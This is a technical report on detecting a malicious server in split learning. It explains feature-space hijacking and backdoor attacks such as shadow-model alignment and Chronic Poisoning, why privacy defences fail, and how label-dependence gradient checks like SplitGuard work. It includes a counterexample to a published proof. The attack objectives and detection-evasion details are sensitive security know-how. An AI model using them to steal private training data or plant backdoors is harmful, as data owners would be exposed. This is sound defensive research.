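# Detecting a tampering server in split learning through label-dependence checks

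## Split learning and what a client can observe

Split learning trains one neural network on two computers that belong to different parties. The client, which owns the data, runs the first few layers, and a remote server with more computing power runs the rest. The raw data stay with the client. Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, set out the protocol with health care and finance in mind. Researchers now also apply split learning to large language models, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) review that work in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*.

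The client's layers learn only from what the server sends back, so a server that abandons the agreed task can train them towards a different goal, such as making private photographs recoverable from the client's output. When the agreed task is classification, clients have a way to notice this, because the signal an honest server returns depends on the label of each example (such as "tumour" or "no tumour"), while the signal in the known attacks does not. Most published detection methods rely on this difference.

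### One training step

A neural network is a chain of functions, called layers, each with adjustable numbers called weights. To train a classifier, a program runs a small batch of examples through the network and compares the predictions with the correct labels to compute the loss, a number that is large when the predictions are bad. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process many thousands of times. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus.

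Because backpropagation goes layer by layer, one machine can stop at a layer boundary and another can continue. The client holds the layers $f$, and the server holds the layers $s$. The cut layer is the last layer of $f$. In the simplest version of split learning, a single step runs as follows.

1. The client runs a batch of private examples $x$ through its layers and obtains $z = f(x)$. This is its forward pass, and $z$ is the intermediate output (many papers call it "smashed data").
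2. The client sends $z$ and the labels $y$ to the server.
3. The server completes the forward pass, which gives the predictions $s(z)$, and computes the loss $L$ from the predictions and the labels.
4. The server backpropagates through its own layers, updates their weights and sends the client $g = \partial L / \partial z$. This is the returned gradient. It gives, for every number in $z$, how the loss would change if that number changed.
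5. The client carries the backpropagation on through $f$. If $\theta$ stands for its weights and $\eta$ for the step size, the update in plain gradient descent is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\partial z / \partial \theta)^{\top} g$.

In the last formula the client computes $\partial z / \partial \theta$ itself. Only $g$ comes from outside.

The client and server exchange large messages. *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where the intermediate output for each image is a block of 64 × 8 × 8 values, or 4,096 numbers. The returned gradient has the same size, so the client receives a separate vector of 4,096 numbers for every example in the batch. The client also knows each example's true label, and later checks depend on this pairing of gradient and label.

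If both sides follow the protocol, training a split network produces the same updates as ordinary training on one machine, as Gupta and Raskar derive from the chain rule. In their measurements, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly the same, at 92.43% with the split and 92.45% without it.

### Who holds the labels

The five steps above describe the label-sharing setup, in which the client sends its labels to the server, and the server makes the final prediction and computes the loss.

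For some clients the labels are as sensitive as the data. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) mention the disease status of patients in *Split learning for health*. The problem is worse with language models, because the label at each position is the next piece of the text. As Liu and colleagues point out, a client that shares its labels has more or less handed over the text.

The private-label setup, also called U-shaped, keeps the labels on the client's machine by giving the client the last layers of the network as well as the first. The server holds only the middle layers. It runs the client's intermediate output through them and sends the result back to the client, whose last layers make the prediction. The client computes the loss, backpropagates through its last layers and sends the resulting gradient to the server. The server is then supposed to continue the backpropagation through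 the middle layers and return the gradient at the cut layer, as before. This setup doubles the communication, and the client's first layers, which process the raw data, still learn from a gradient that the server supplies.

### Several clients

In the original protocol, several clients train one network by taking turns. Each client runs one or more training steps with the server, then passes the current weights of its layers to the next client in a fixed circular order, either directly or through a store of encrypted weights. The encryption matters because a server that knew those weights could build a decoder for the intermediate outputs. The server keeps its own layers and continues training them with each client in turn.

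Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues (2023) observe in *SplitOut* that this makes many clients logically equivalent to one client with all the data, because the network changes one batch at a time either way. Reasoning about a single client is therefore usually enough, although newer variants train clients in parallel.

### Why clients accept the arrangement

The first reason is computing power. Vepakomma and colleagues compared the work per client when 100 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Split learning took 0.1548 teraflops for each client. Federated learning, in which every client trains a full copy of the model, took 29.4, about 190 times as much. Those are old numbers for a small network, but the pressure has grown since. According to *SplitLite* (2026), adapting Llama-3.2-3B, a fairly small language model, takes more than 16 GB of graphics memory even with a technique that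 trains only a small set of added weights. Many phones and other edge devices do not have that. (Split learning does not automatically solve the problem either: Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, warn that the work left on a small device, communication and protective measures included, may still exceed its budget.)

The other reason is that some owners may not share their data. American hospitals, for instance, have to comply with the health privacy law HIPAA, and a single hospital often has too few images to train a good classifier alone. Gupta and Raskar found that training together raised accuracy from 72.53% for one client with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data to 92.45% for ten such clients.

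In exchange, the client has to trust the server not to work out the private data from the intermediate outputs, and to return the gradient of the agreed task.

Gupta and Raskar argued that the server could not invert the client's outputs without the client's weights, and that it could not find those weights by search. A fully connected layer with $N$ outputs has at least $N!$ equivalent arrangements, so with 4,096 outputs, trying one arrangement per second would take longer than the present age of the universe. This argument assumes that the server tries to guess the weights. A server that sends false gradients can steer the weights instead, which leaves it much less to guess. In *Unleashing the Tiger*, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) called the original protection "security through obscurity" and broke it with an attack of this kind, feature-space hijacking.

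Ordinary network security does not help here. Alkharsh and colleagues point out that authenticating a message establishes where it came from and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the sender did the prescribed computation. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists the lack of robust ways to verify the training among split learning's main limitations.

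### What the client sees

A client in split learning can inspect:

- its own examples and their labels;
- its own layers, including their weights and everything they output;
- the returned gradients, one vector per example at every step;
- in the private-label setup, also the output of the server's layers, and the predictions and loss that the client computes from it.

The client cannot see the weights of the server's layers or the objective the server used to compute the gradient. In the label-sharing setup, it also cannot see the loss unless the server reports one.

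Clients do not always know the architecture of the server's part of the network, meaning the number and type of its layers. Pasquini and colleagues describe a setup in which the clients choose the architecture of the whole network and inform the server, whereas Gupta and Raskar list control over the architecture among the things the server's owner wants. Knowing the architecture is useful because a client can then simulate honest training on its own machine.

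In federated learning, the client holds the whole model in every round, so it can measure the model's accuracy on its own data. A split learning client cannot do this because it holds only part of the model, which cannot classify anything on its own.

A client could ask the server for the accuracy, but Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021) explain in *SplitGuard* that the answer would be unreliable, because the server receives all the intermediate outputs and can use them to train a legitimate model on the side, which it then uses whenever the client wants a test. Pasquini and colleagues add that clients normally depend on the server for the validation error, which tells them when to stop training. A dishonest server can therefore keep them training for as long as its attack needs.

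The private-label setup is not much safer, even though the client computes the loss itself. The server can feed the client's last layers any values it likes, ignore the gradient the client sends back, and return an unrelated gradient to the first layers. To make the loss fall convincingly, it could again train an honest middle section on the side. The loss reflects the values the client received, which may be unrelated to the gradient it received.

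A more promising idea is for the client to train a small classifier of its own on its intermediate outputs. If the server had diverted the first layers to some other task, one might expect their outputs to be poor material for classification. Erdoğan and colleagues tried this in *SplitGuard* with a classifier of one linear layer, and compared an honest server with one that trained the network on random labels:

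| Dataset | Client's classifier, honest server | Client's classifier, random-label server |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 92.13% | 91.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 28.26% | 28.88% |

The client could not have told the two servers apart. The experiment did not use a real data-stealing attack, but such an attack should be even harder to spot this way, because a server can rebuild the original image only if the outputs retain plenty of information about what the image shows.

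That leaves the returned gradients for the client to check. A hijacking server could replace anything else it sends with something harmless, but not the gradients, because it uses them to carry out the attack.

### Kinds of server and kinds of error

Research on split learning distinguishes two kinds of untrustworthy server. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives. *Gradient Mirage* (2026) specifies that such a server may log everything that legitimately passes through it and analyse the logs offline. A malicious server departs from the protocol. This report concerns one such departure, training-hijacking, in which the server returns gradients of its own objective instead of the agreed task's.

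Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, note that passive attacks are harder to detect than active ones. No test of the gradients can expose an honest-but-curious server, because it returns the same gradients as a well-meaning server. This gap matters because such a server can reconstruct client inputs with high fidelity, as in attacks cited by Cihangiroglu and colleagues. Label-dependence checks are aimed only at malicious servers.

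The true positive rate is the share of attacked training runs that a check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest runs that it flags. A check that flags 97 of 100 attacked runs and 4 of 100 honest ones has rates of 0.97 and 0.04. Judging a check requires both rates, because one that flags every run has a perfect true positive rate but also a false positive rate of 1.

### Comparing two gradients

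To test gradients, a client needs a measure of how alike two of them are. A gradient is a list of numbers, so one can treat it as an arrow with a direction and a length. The cosine similarity of two gradients $u$ and $v$, which Fu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose*, use for their check, is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $u \cdot v$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\lVert u \rVert$ is the length of $u$. The result lies between −1 and 1. *SplitGuard* uses the angle between the gradients, which is the arccosine of that number.

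The two-entry gradients $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$ both have length 5, and $u \cdot v = 12 + 12 = 24$, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and the angle between them is about 16 degrees. They would push the client's outputs in nearly the same direction. If $v$ is $(-4, 3)$ instead, the products cancel, so the similarity is 0 and the angle is 90 degrees. If $v$ is $(-3, -4)$, the similarity is −1, the angle is 180 degrees, and the two gradients would cancel each other. The same calculation applies to gradients with 4,096 entries.

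Cosine similarity does not depend on the lengths of the gradients. The gradients $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ have a cosine similarity of 1, although the second would move the outputs twice as far. *SplitGuard* therefore compares the lengths of gradients as well as their angles.

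## How a server can replace the client's training task

The client's update rule works with any gradient of the right size. If the server picks some function $L'$ of the intermediate outputs and returns $\partial L' / \partial z$ instead of the agreed gradient, the client's backpropagation will lower $L'$ step by step, and its program will run without an error. This substitution is enough for training-hijacking, a term Erdoğan and colleagues coined in *SplitGuard*.

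The server holds $z$, so it can compute how $L'$ changes with $z$. The client computes the other factor in the chain rule, $\partial z / \partial \theta$, so the server does not need to know the client's weights or even how many layers the client has.

### The objectives of feature-space hijacking

In the feature-space hijacking attack (FSHA) of Pasquini and colleagues, the server tries to reconstruct the private image behind each intermediate output. It cannot learn to do this directly because it never has a private image paired with its output. Instead, it learns to invert a network of its own, then trains the client's layers to produce the same kind of output as that network.

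For the first part the server needs a collection of similar images, such as other faces if the client trains on faces. On these it trains an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder $\tilde f$ that turns an image into a block of numbers the size of the client's intermediate output, and a decoder $\tilde f^{-1}$ that turns the block back into an image. The loss is the distance $d$ between the original and the restored image, for instance the mean squared difference of their pixels:

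$$L_{\text{auto}} = d\big(\tilde f^{-1}(\tilde f(x_{\text{pub}})),\; x_{\text{pub}}\big)$$

The decoder can now read the encoder's outputs, but not yet the client's. Ideally the server would penalise the difference between $f(x)$ and $\tilde f(x)$ for each private image $x$. It cannot compute $\tilde f(x)$ without having $x$, though, so it uses a third network as a substitute. This is the discriminator $D$, which takes a block of numbers and estimates the probability that it came from the server's encoder rather than from the client. Its loss is

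$$L_D = \log\big(1 - D(\tilde f(x_{\text{pub}}))\big) + \log D(f(x_{\text{priv}}))$$

and it falls as $D$ gives values near 1 to the encoder's outputs and values near 0 to the client's. The client's layers get the opposite goal:

$$L_f = \log\big(1 - D(f(x_{\text{priv}}))\big)$$

If $D$ gives a client output a probability of 0.1, this loss is $\log 0.9 \approx -0.11$. If $D$ gives it 0.9, the loss drops to $\log 0.1 \approx -2.30$. The server returns the gradient of $L_f$, so each update makes the client's outputs harder to tell from the encoder's, while $D$ keeps getting better at telling them apart. The detection methods rely on the fact that $L_f$ does not include the label $y$.

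Pasquini and colleagues train all of this at once during the split learning run. *SplitGuard* describes the autoencoder as ready beforehand, but this difference does not affect the client's loss. Once the two kinds of output overlap, the server applies its decoder to what the client sends to get $\tilde f^{-1}(f(x))$, an approximation of $x$.

The discriminator only pushes the client's outputs into the same region as the encoder's outputs. Nothing in $L_f$ requires the client to put a picture of a bag where the encoder would have put a bag. In practice the reconstructions usually match their originals, but Gawron and Stubbings (2022), in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, found a failure that seems to be of this kind. They attacked a client that trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and removed all bags from the server's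 collection. Some of the client's bags came back as shoes, which they suggest may be because the two activate similar features.

### What the server has to know

In Pasquini and colleagues' attack model, the server knows neither the task nor the architecture or weights of the client's layers. It needs the collection of similar images to train the autoencoder, but these images need no labels and do not have to come from the client's data. Some earlier work on attacking split learning made a much stronger assumption, that the attacker had obtained private examples together with their intermediate outputs.

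Hiding the labels from the server does not prevent this attack, because the server does not need them. In the private-label setup, the server still supplies the gradient for the client's first layers, so it can return the gradient of $L_f$ as before. Pasquini and colleagues add that the attack also works when several parties each run a slice of the network. A dishonest party can swap the gradient at its own position, and the honest parties between it and the data will unknowingly pass down gradients for the new objective.

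The attack's effectiveness does not depend on the number of clients, though it may improve in variants that train clients in parallel, because the discriminator receives larger batches. The server also learns whose image it has reconstructed, since each client's outputs arrive separately.

### What the attack recovered

Pasquini and colleagues first tested the attack under favourable conditions, using the training part of a dataset as the private images and the validation part as the server's collection. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the server could accurately reconstruct the private images within about 1,000 training steps. Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, took about 2,000 steps, and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, took about 3,000. With batches of 64 images, the size Gawron and Stubbings used to reproduce the attack, 1,000 steps are little more than one pass through MNIST's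 60,000 training images. A client therefore has to detect such an attack very early in training to stop it in time.

The step count understates how hard a test Omniglot is, because the dataset has 1,623 classes with only a few examples of each. The server's networks still handled this wide variety of shapes.

Running more layers on the client's side did not prevent the attack. Pasquini and colleagues compared four positions of the cut, and the deeper ones slowed the attack but hardly changed the final error. Extra client layers are a standard recommendation against an honest-but-curious server, which has to invert whatever the agreed training produces, but a hijacking server trains those layers too.

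The server's collection in these results came from the same source as the private data, but the attack also worked with data from a different source. When the private data was CelebA and the server held UTKFace, another set of face photographs with a much wider range of ages and ethnicities, Pasquini and colleagues found that the reconstruction error barely rose. The attack worked about as well with the two datasets swapped, and the server recovered pictures of infants and greyscale photographs although CelebA has neither. Results were consistent on two sets of skin images for diagnosing melanoma, a task closer to the medical uses that split learning's inventors had in mind.

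They also removed one digit at a time from the server's MNIST images. The server could still reconstruct the missing digit with only slightly more error than the others, except for zero, where the error was clearly higher. In Gawron and Stubbings's Fashion-MNIST runs, however, removing a class lowered the precision, and they concluded that the attack works better the more similar the server's data is to the client's.

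How good the pictures get also depends on the kind of image. In *SplitOut*, Erdoğan and colleagues let the attack run undetected and compared the results with the originals using the structural similarity index, on which identical images score 1:

| Dataset | Similarity of reconstruction to original |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.23 |

The attack is much weaker on varied photographs than on digits, at least in that experimental setup. A client with varied photographs may still be at risk, because the server may want only one attribute of each picture. Pasquini and colleagues replaced the decoder with a simple classifier for one attribute, which requires a collection labelled for that attribute, and left the rest of the attack unchanged. The client's layers then learn to produce outputs from which the server can easily infer the attribute.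 The server identified the sex of the person in CelebA and UTKFace photographs with over 90% accuracy in every combination of the two datasets, and in fewer steps than a full reconstruction takes.

### The same step in a backdoor attack

An attacker who controls the server may also aim to corrupt the model rather than steal data. One way is to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input carries a certain mark, or trigger. For example, an image classifier might recognise cats correctly but label a cat "dog" when the picture contains a small white square. Attackers normally plant a backdoor by adding marked examples to the training data, but a split learning server cannot do this because the data are on the client's machine.

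Fangchao Yu and colleagues found a way round this in 2023, which Erdoğan and colleagues describe in *SplitOut*. The server first trains its own network, called a shadow model, on public images, some of which carry the trigger. The shadow model learns both to classify the images and to make the trigger stand out in its outputs. The server then uses a discriminator to make the client's outputs resemble the shadow model's, exactly as FSHA makes them resemble the encoder's. The client's layers learn to pass the trigger on, and the server's layers can act on it.

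Erdoğan and colleagues call this shared step feature-space alignment, and at the time of *SplitOut* every published training-hijacking attack used it. They also point out that training-hijacking does not require it. A server could pursue another objective whose gradients look quite different, and a detection method tested only on alignment attacks might miss it. In *IBAS*, a backdoor attack from 2025, the server instead alters some of the intermediate outputs it has received to influence the gradients.

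Pure alignment makes the client's layers forget the agreed task. *Chronic Poisoning*, a 2024 follow-up by Yu, Zeng and colleagues, therefore starts with honest training and later combines the alignment loss with the loss of the agreed task. On MNIST the backdoor worked 92.8% of the time, while ordinary accuracy fell from 99.1% to 94.3%. On CIFAR-10 it worked 91.8% of the time, and accuracy fell from 93.9% to 88.2%. A client that has never seen an honest run of the same network would have trouble recognising an accuracy drop of five or six points as an attack. Because the combined loss includes the labels, the returned gradients depend on them to some degree, unlike those of plain FSHA.

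### Defences that leave the server in control

Before anyone tried to detect hijacking, researchers hoped to make the intermediate outputs less revealing. One proposal uses distance correlation, a statistical measure of how strongly two sets of numbers depend on each other. The client adds the distance correlation between its images and its outputs to the loss, so that training removes whatever the task does not need. The total loss is

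$$\alpha_1 \cdot \text{DCOR}(x, f(x)) + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{TASK}$$

where the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the balance between privacy and usefulness. The client can compute the first term without the server's help.

The server computes the second term, however, and a dishonest server puts its own objective there. Pasquini and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST with values of $\alpha_1$ between 100 and 10,000. Only the very high values stopped the attack, and those would also have stopped an honest server from training anything useful. When they multiplied the server's loss by 25, even those values no longer worked. The direction of the update depends only on the ratio of the two terms, so this factor reduces a privacy weight of 10,000 to an effective 400.

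A client could limit this trick by capping the length of the gradients it accepts, but the cap would also weaken an honest server's gradients. The server can also design an encoder whose outputs have a low distance correlation with the images but are still invertible, so that the client's privacy term no longer conflicts with the attack.

Differential privacy looks like a stronger defense because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits each example's influence on the trained model by shortening overly long gradients and adding random noise before the weights are updated. Smaller values of the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ mean more noise and a stronger guarantee. Gawron and Stubbings applied this method to the client's gradients while a server ran FSHA against the client on MNIST.

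With $\varepsilon = 10$, the reconstructions were poor after 10,000 steps, when the error was still falling, and clear after 100,000. With the much stricter $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the error after 100,000 steps was considerably higher but also still falling. Gawron and Stubbings concluded that differential privacy "can at most delay FSHA convergence". For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ this is an extrapolation, since they did not run the attack to convergence, but the trend supports it.

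The guarantee limits what someone can learn about the training examples from the finished model, so this attack does not violate it. An FSHA server decodes each private image from $f(x)$, which the protocol requires the client to send, and extracts nothing from the model's weights. The attack only needs the client's layers to be able to learn, and a defence that prevented this would leave the client with no reason to train.

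A server that decides when training stops can wait out a tenfold delay, even though 100,000 steps are about 100 passes through the data. The delay helps more when combined with detection, as Erdoğan and colleagues note in *SplitGuard*, because it gives the client more time to find signs of an attack.

Removing information before training did help somewhat in Gawron and Stubbings's experiments. They compressed the CelebA photographs with principal component analysis, which keeps only the few directions in which the data vary most. With strong compression, the people in the reconstructed photographs were no longer identifiable. Unlike the other defences, this works because the server cannot recover information that never entered the network. However, the classifier must use the same degraded images, and the server may still be able to infer sensitive attributes. Khan and Michalas report that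 an activation function that randomises the values passing between client and server mitigates FSHA.

### Checks that a hijacking server can pass

Pasquini and colleagues doubted that clients could detect the attack, because they see so little of the network. A tampering server can keep a separate model that produces good accuracy and a falling loss, so neither is evidence that the server is honest. In the private-label setup, the server can improve that model with the gradient the client returns, while the client's first layers learn only from the discriminator.

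In the *SplitGuard* test, the client could not use its own linear classifier to distinguish a random-label server from an honest one, although the complete network performed very differently under the two. On MNIST, the complete network scored 98.09% under honest training and 8.62% under the random-label server, about what guessing among ten digits would give. The client's classifier lost less than one percentage point. On Fashion-MNIST, it scored higher under the random-label server (83.18%) than under the honest one (81.53%).

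## Why honest gradients depend on labels and hijacked ones do not

The case for checking the returned gradients instead has five premises:

1. The loss of the agreed task uses the labels.
2. The attacker's loss does not.
3. This difference reaches the returned gradient, even though many layers may lie between it and the loss.
4. The client can see the difference before the attack succeeds.
5. The server cannot imitate an honest gradient's label dependence without giving up the attack.

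Premises 1 and 2 follow from the formulas for the two losses, and premise 3 follows from them by calculus. Premises 4 and 5 depend on experiments, and premise 5 is the weakest.

### The gradient at the final scores

A classifier for $K$ classes ends with $K$ numbers, its final scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ (also called logits). The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

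The usual loss for an example with label $c$ is the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_c$. Written in terms of the scores, this is $L = -r_c + \log \sum_j e^{r_j}$. The derivative of the second part with respect to $r_i$ is $p_i$, and the first part subtracts 1 for the correct class only. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = p - y$$

where $y$ is the one-hot label, a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 everywhere else. The only negative entry of $p - y$ belongs to the correct class, so anyone who saw this gradient could read the label from it. Liu and Lyu (2022), in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, start from this formula to show how an attacker can steal labels.

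The discriminator in FSHA has a single final score $t$, and its estimated probability is $D = \sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the sigmoid function. The client's loss is $L_f = \log(1 - \sigma(t))$. The derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so

$$\frac{\partial L_f}{\partial t} = -\frac{\sigma(t)\,(1-\sigma(t))}{1-\sigma(t)} = -\sigma(t)$$

as Fu and colleagues also derive. An output to which the discriminator gives a probability of 0.9 gets a gradient of −0.9, whatever its label. In their own experiments Pasquini and colleagues used a more stable variant called the Wasserstein loss, which trains the client simply to raise the score. The gradient at the score is then −1 for every example.

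### An example with ten classes

Suppose an untrained classifier for ten classes gives each class a probability of 0.1. The gradient at the final scores is then −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the other nine. Its squared length is 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.9.

Two examples with the same label have identical gradients, so their cosine similarity is 1. If the labels differ, the products of matching entries are −0.09 in two places and 0.01 in the other eight, which add up to −0.1. Dividing by the product of the gradients' lengths, 0.9, gives a cosine similarity of −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. With $K$ classes, the similarity between gradients for different labels is $-1/(K-1)$, which is −1 for two classes and almost 0 for a hundred.

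The two kinds of pair separate even when the predictions are not uniform. The cosine similarity of two gradients at the final scores is always at least 1/2 if their labels agree and at most 1/2 if they differ. Let $a = 1 - p_c$ be the probability that the network gives to wrong classes. The gradient has $-a$ in the entry for the correct class and positive entries adding up to $a$ elsewhere, so its length is at most $a\sqrt{2}$. For two examples with the same label and wrong-class probabilities $a$ and $a'$, the correct class contributes $aa'$ to the dot product and no other class contributes a negative amount, so the cosine is at least $aa'/(2aa') = 1/2$. A similar calculation gives the limit for different labels. A pair with different labels reaches 1/2 only if, for both examples, all the probability given to wrong classes falls on the same third class.

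If $h$ is the input to a discriminator's last layer, the score is $t = w \cdot h + b$ with fixed weights $w$, and the gradient at $h$ is $-\sigma(t)\,w$. The factor $\sigma(t)$ changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so all gradients at $h$ have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other, regardless of label.

### From the scores to the cut layer

The client receives the gradient at the cut layer, usually many layers further down. Let $J(z)$ be the matrix of derivatives $\partial r / \partial z$, which describes how each final score responds to each number in the intermediate output $z$. By the chain rule, the two kinds of server return

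$$g_{\text{honest}} = J(z)^{\top}(p - y), \qquad g_{\text{hijacked}} = -\sigma(t)\,\nabla_z t$$

If the client changes an example's label from $i$ to $j$ and nothing else, the honest gradient changes by $\nabla_z (r_i - r_j)$. This is zero only if no small change in $z$ would affect the difference between the server's scores for the two classes. Premise 3 therefore holds whenever the server's network uses the client's output to tell the classes apart.

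However, the cosine values change as the gradients pass back through the network. Liu and Lyu treat the angle between two gradients one layer below the scores as equal to the angle between the two vectors $p - y$. This is exact only if the weight vectors of the different classes are perpendicular and equally long, which is roughly true of a wide layer with random initial weights.

The matrix $J(z)$ also differs from example to example. Most image networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and pass no gradient back for them. Two pictures of the same digit activate different units, so even identical vectors $p - y$ produce different gradients at the cut layer, and same-label similarities fall below 1. A discriminator's gradients also vary, because $\nabla_z t$ depends on the picture.

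Fu and colleagues observed only non-negative similarities at the cut layer between gradients from examples with different labels, rather than the −1/9 in the example. They do not explain this. One possible cause is that a network early in training often favours one class for nearly every input, and two examples that it mistakes for the same third class can have similar gradients despite their different labels.

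Another possible cause is a direction common to all the gradients. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, studied classifiers for two classes that have a single final score $h$. For two examples $a$ and $b$ with predicted probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$ of the positive class,

$$\cos(g_a, g_b) = \operatorname{sgn}(p_a - y_a)\,\operatorname{sgn}(p_b - y_b)\,\cos(\nabla h_a, \nabla h_b)$$

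The two signs agree when the labels agree and differ otherwise. Li and colleagues found that the last factor was positive for every pair when training on advertising data, so the sign of the cosine showed whether two labels matched. A discriminator also outputs a single score, but the gradient with respect to that score is always negative. If the last factor is also positive for every pair in the discriminator, all hijacked gradients form acute angles with each other.

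Li and colleagues attribute the positive factor to activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. This cannot be the full reason, because weights can be negative. For example, two ReLU units can compute $|z|$, whose slope is −1 for negative $z$ and 1 for positive $z$.

How much of the label survives at the cut layer is therefore a question for measurement. Liu and Lyu scaled honest gradients to equal length, sorted them into as many groups as there were classes and named each group after one example with a known label. Just below the scores, this recovered every label on all six of their datasets. They then moved the cut to directly behind the first layer, as far from the loss as possible:

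| Dataset | Classes | Labels recovered | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.9% | 9.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 99.5% | 9.9% |
| Dogs vs. Cats | 2 | 99.0% | 49.7% |
| Tissue images (cancer or not) | 2 | 96.4% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 74.5% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 22.1% | 0.9% |

A client looking for tampering has an easier task because it knows all the labels and only has to check whether the gradients reflect them. Still, the low figure for CIFAR-100 suggests that the contrast is weaker with many classes. *HASSLE* (2025), which describes an attack on a related form of distributed training, reports that the similarity of gradient directions does not follow directly from the formulas when there are more than two classes. It also reports that earlier label-inference methods got much worse with several classes when more than one layer lay above the cut.

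### The propositions of Fu and colleagues

Fu and colleagues tried to prove that honest and hijacked gradients differ in a way that a client can measure. They take three random examples: $X_0$ and $X_1$ have the same label and $X_2$ has a different one. If $g(X)$ is the returned gradient for $X$, their propositions are:

- **Proposition 1.** If the gradients come from the FSHA discriminator, the expected value of $g(X_1) - g(X_2)$ is zero.
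- **Proposition 2.** If they come from a classifier, it is not zero.
- **Proposition 3.** The expected value of $g(X_0) \cdot g(X_1) - g(X_0) \cdot g(X_2)$ is therefore zero for the discriminator and non-zero for the classifier.

Backpropagating $-\sigma(t)$ to the cut layer gives a gradient whose formula contains no label, but its average can still differ between classes because it depends on the client's output, which differs between classes. The last step in the proof of Proposition 1, that the average must be the same for every class because the formula contains no label, is therefore wrong.

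In a small counterexample, the client's output is a single number, 1 for every bag and −1 for every shoe, and the server's encoder outputs 3 and −3. A discriminator with the score $t = |z| - 2$ tells the two sources apart. It gives the encoder's outputs a probability of $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ of coming from the encoder, and the client's outputs $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$. The returned gradient is −0.27 for bags and 0.27 for shoes, because the slope of $|z|$ has opposite signs at 1 and −1. Training then moves the bags up towards 3 and the shoes down towards −3, as the attacker wants.

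The averages of the two classes differ by 0.54, although they should be equal under Proposition 1. The gradients of two bags have a product of 0.07 and a cosine similarity of 1, while those of a bag and a shoe have a product of −0.07 and a cosine similarity of −1. On this measure, the hijacking server would look like a perfect classifier even though it never used a label.

Gradients can also differ by class in practice when the loss uses no labels. In *No Train, all Gain*, Simoncini, Gidaris and colleagues (2024) computed the gradients of several such losses and classified images by finding others with similar gradients. With one of these losses, on a dataset of flower photographs, this was 10.1% more accurate than comparing the network's ordinary outputs. Their networks had already finished training, and they took gradients with respect to weights, so the result does not directly apply to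 a discriminator at the cut layer. It does show that a loss without labels can give different classes different average gradients.

The backdoor attack in *SplitOut* may be a more practical case. Its shadow model learns to classify public images and so tends to separate the classes. Aligning the client with this model could push different classes in different directions, even if the server has none of the client's labels. The FSHA variant that infers a single attribute may have the same effect if the attribute is related to the client's classes.

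The proof of Proposition 2 is also too weak. Fu and colleagues suppose that two classes have equal average gradients and argue that each update would then move the centres of both classes by the same amount, so the network could never learn to separate them. But an update changes the client's weights, not its outputs directly, so the two centres can move differently even when their average gradients are equal. The server's layers can also learn to separate classes whose centres do not move. At most, the argument shows that the averages cannot stay equal throughout a training run in which the client's layers have something to learn.

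There is a simple way to restate what their comparison measures. Call the average gradients of two classes $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and let $X_0$ come from each class equally often. The expected difference in Proposition 3 is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2$$

for an honest and a hijacking server alike. In the example with bags and shoes it is about 0.14. At the final scores of the untrained ten-class network it is 1, because the one-hot labels put the classes that far apart from the start. Fu and colleagues' method needs this distance to be clearly larger under honest training, which is plausible and fits their measurements, but their proofs do not establish it.

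### Two kinds of label dependence

The phrase "does not depend on the label" has so far covered two claims. The first is about a single example. If a client sends the same output twice with different labels, and the server is in the same state both times, a label-blind loss returns exactly the same gradient. In *SplitGuard*, Erdoğan and colleagues make this observation about the FSHA loss. This claim needs no assumption about the data, and it also holds for the bag-and-shoe server, where a bag labeled "shoe" still gets −0.27.

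The other claim is that gradients for different examples are as similar between classes as within them. For a label-blind server, this is only an empirical pattern, which may be close to true for one dataset and discriminator and false for another.

The exact version is hard to test directly. A server normally updates its weights after every batch, so its state changes between the two submissions, and submitting the same output twice would look suspicious. A client can instead compare many altered-label batches with many ordinary ones. If the client picks the altered batches at random and the server's loss ignores labels, the two groups of gradients are random samples from the same source. Any differences between them are then due to chance and to changes in the server over time. *SplitGuard* uses this approach. Gradients Scrutinizer, the detection method of Fu and colleagues, relies on the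 empirical regularity but does not require the client to send false labels.

### When the honest signal is weak

Premise 4 requires the signal to appear before the attacker has usable reconstructions. On MNIST, this leaves the client fewer than 1,000 steps, starting from an untrained network.

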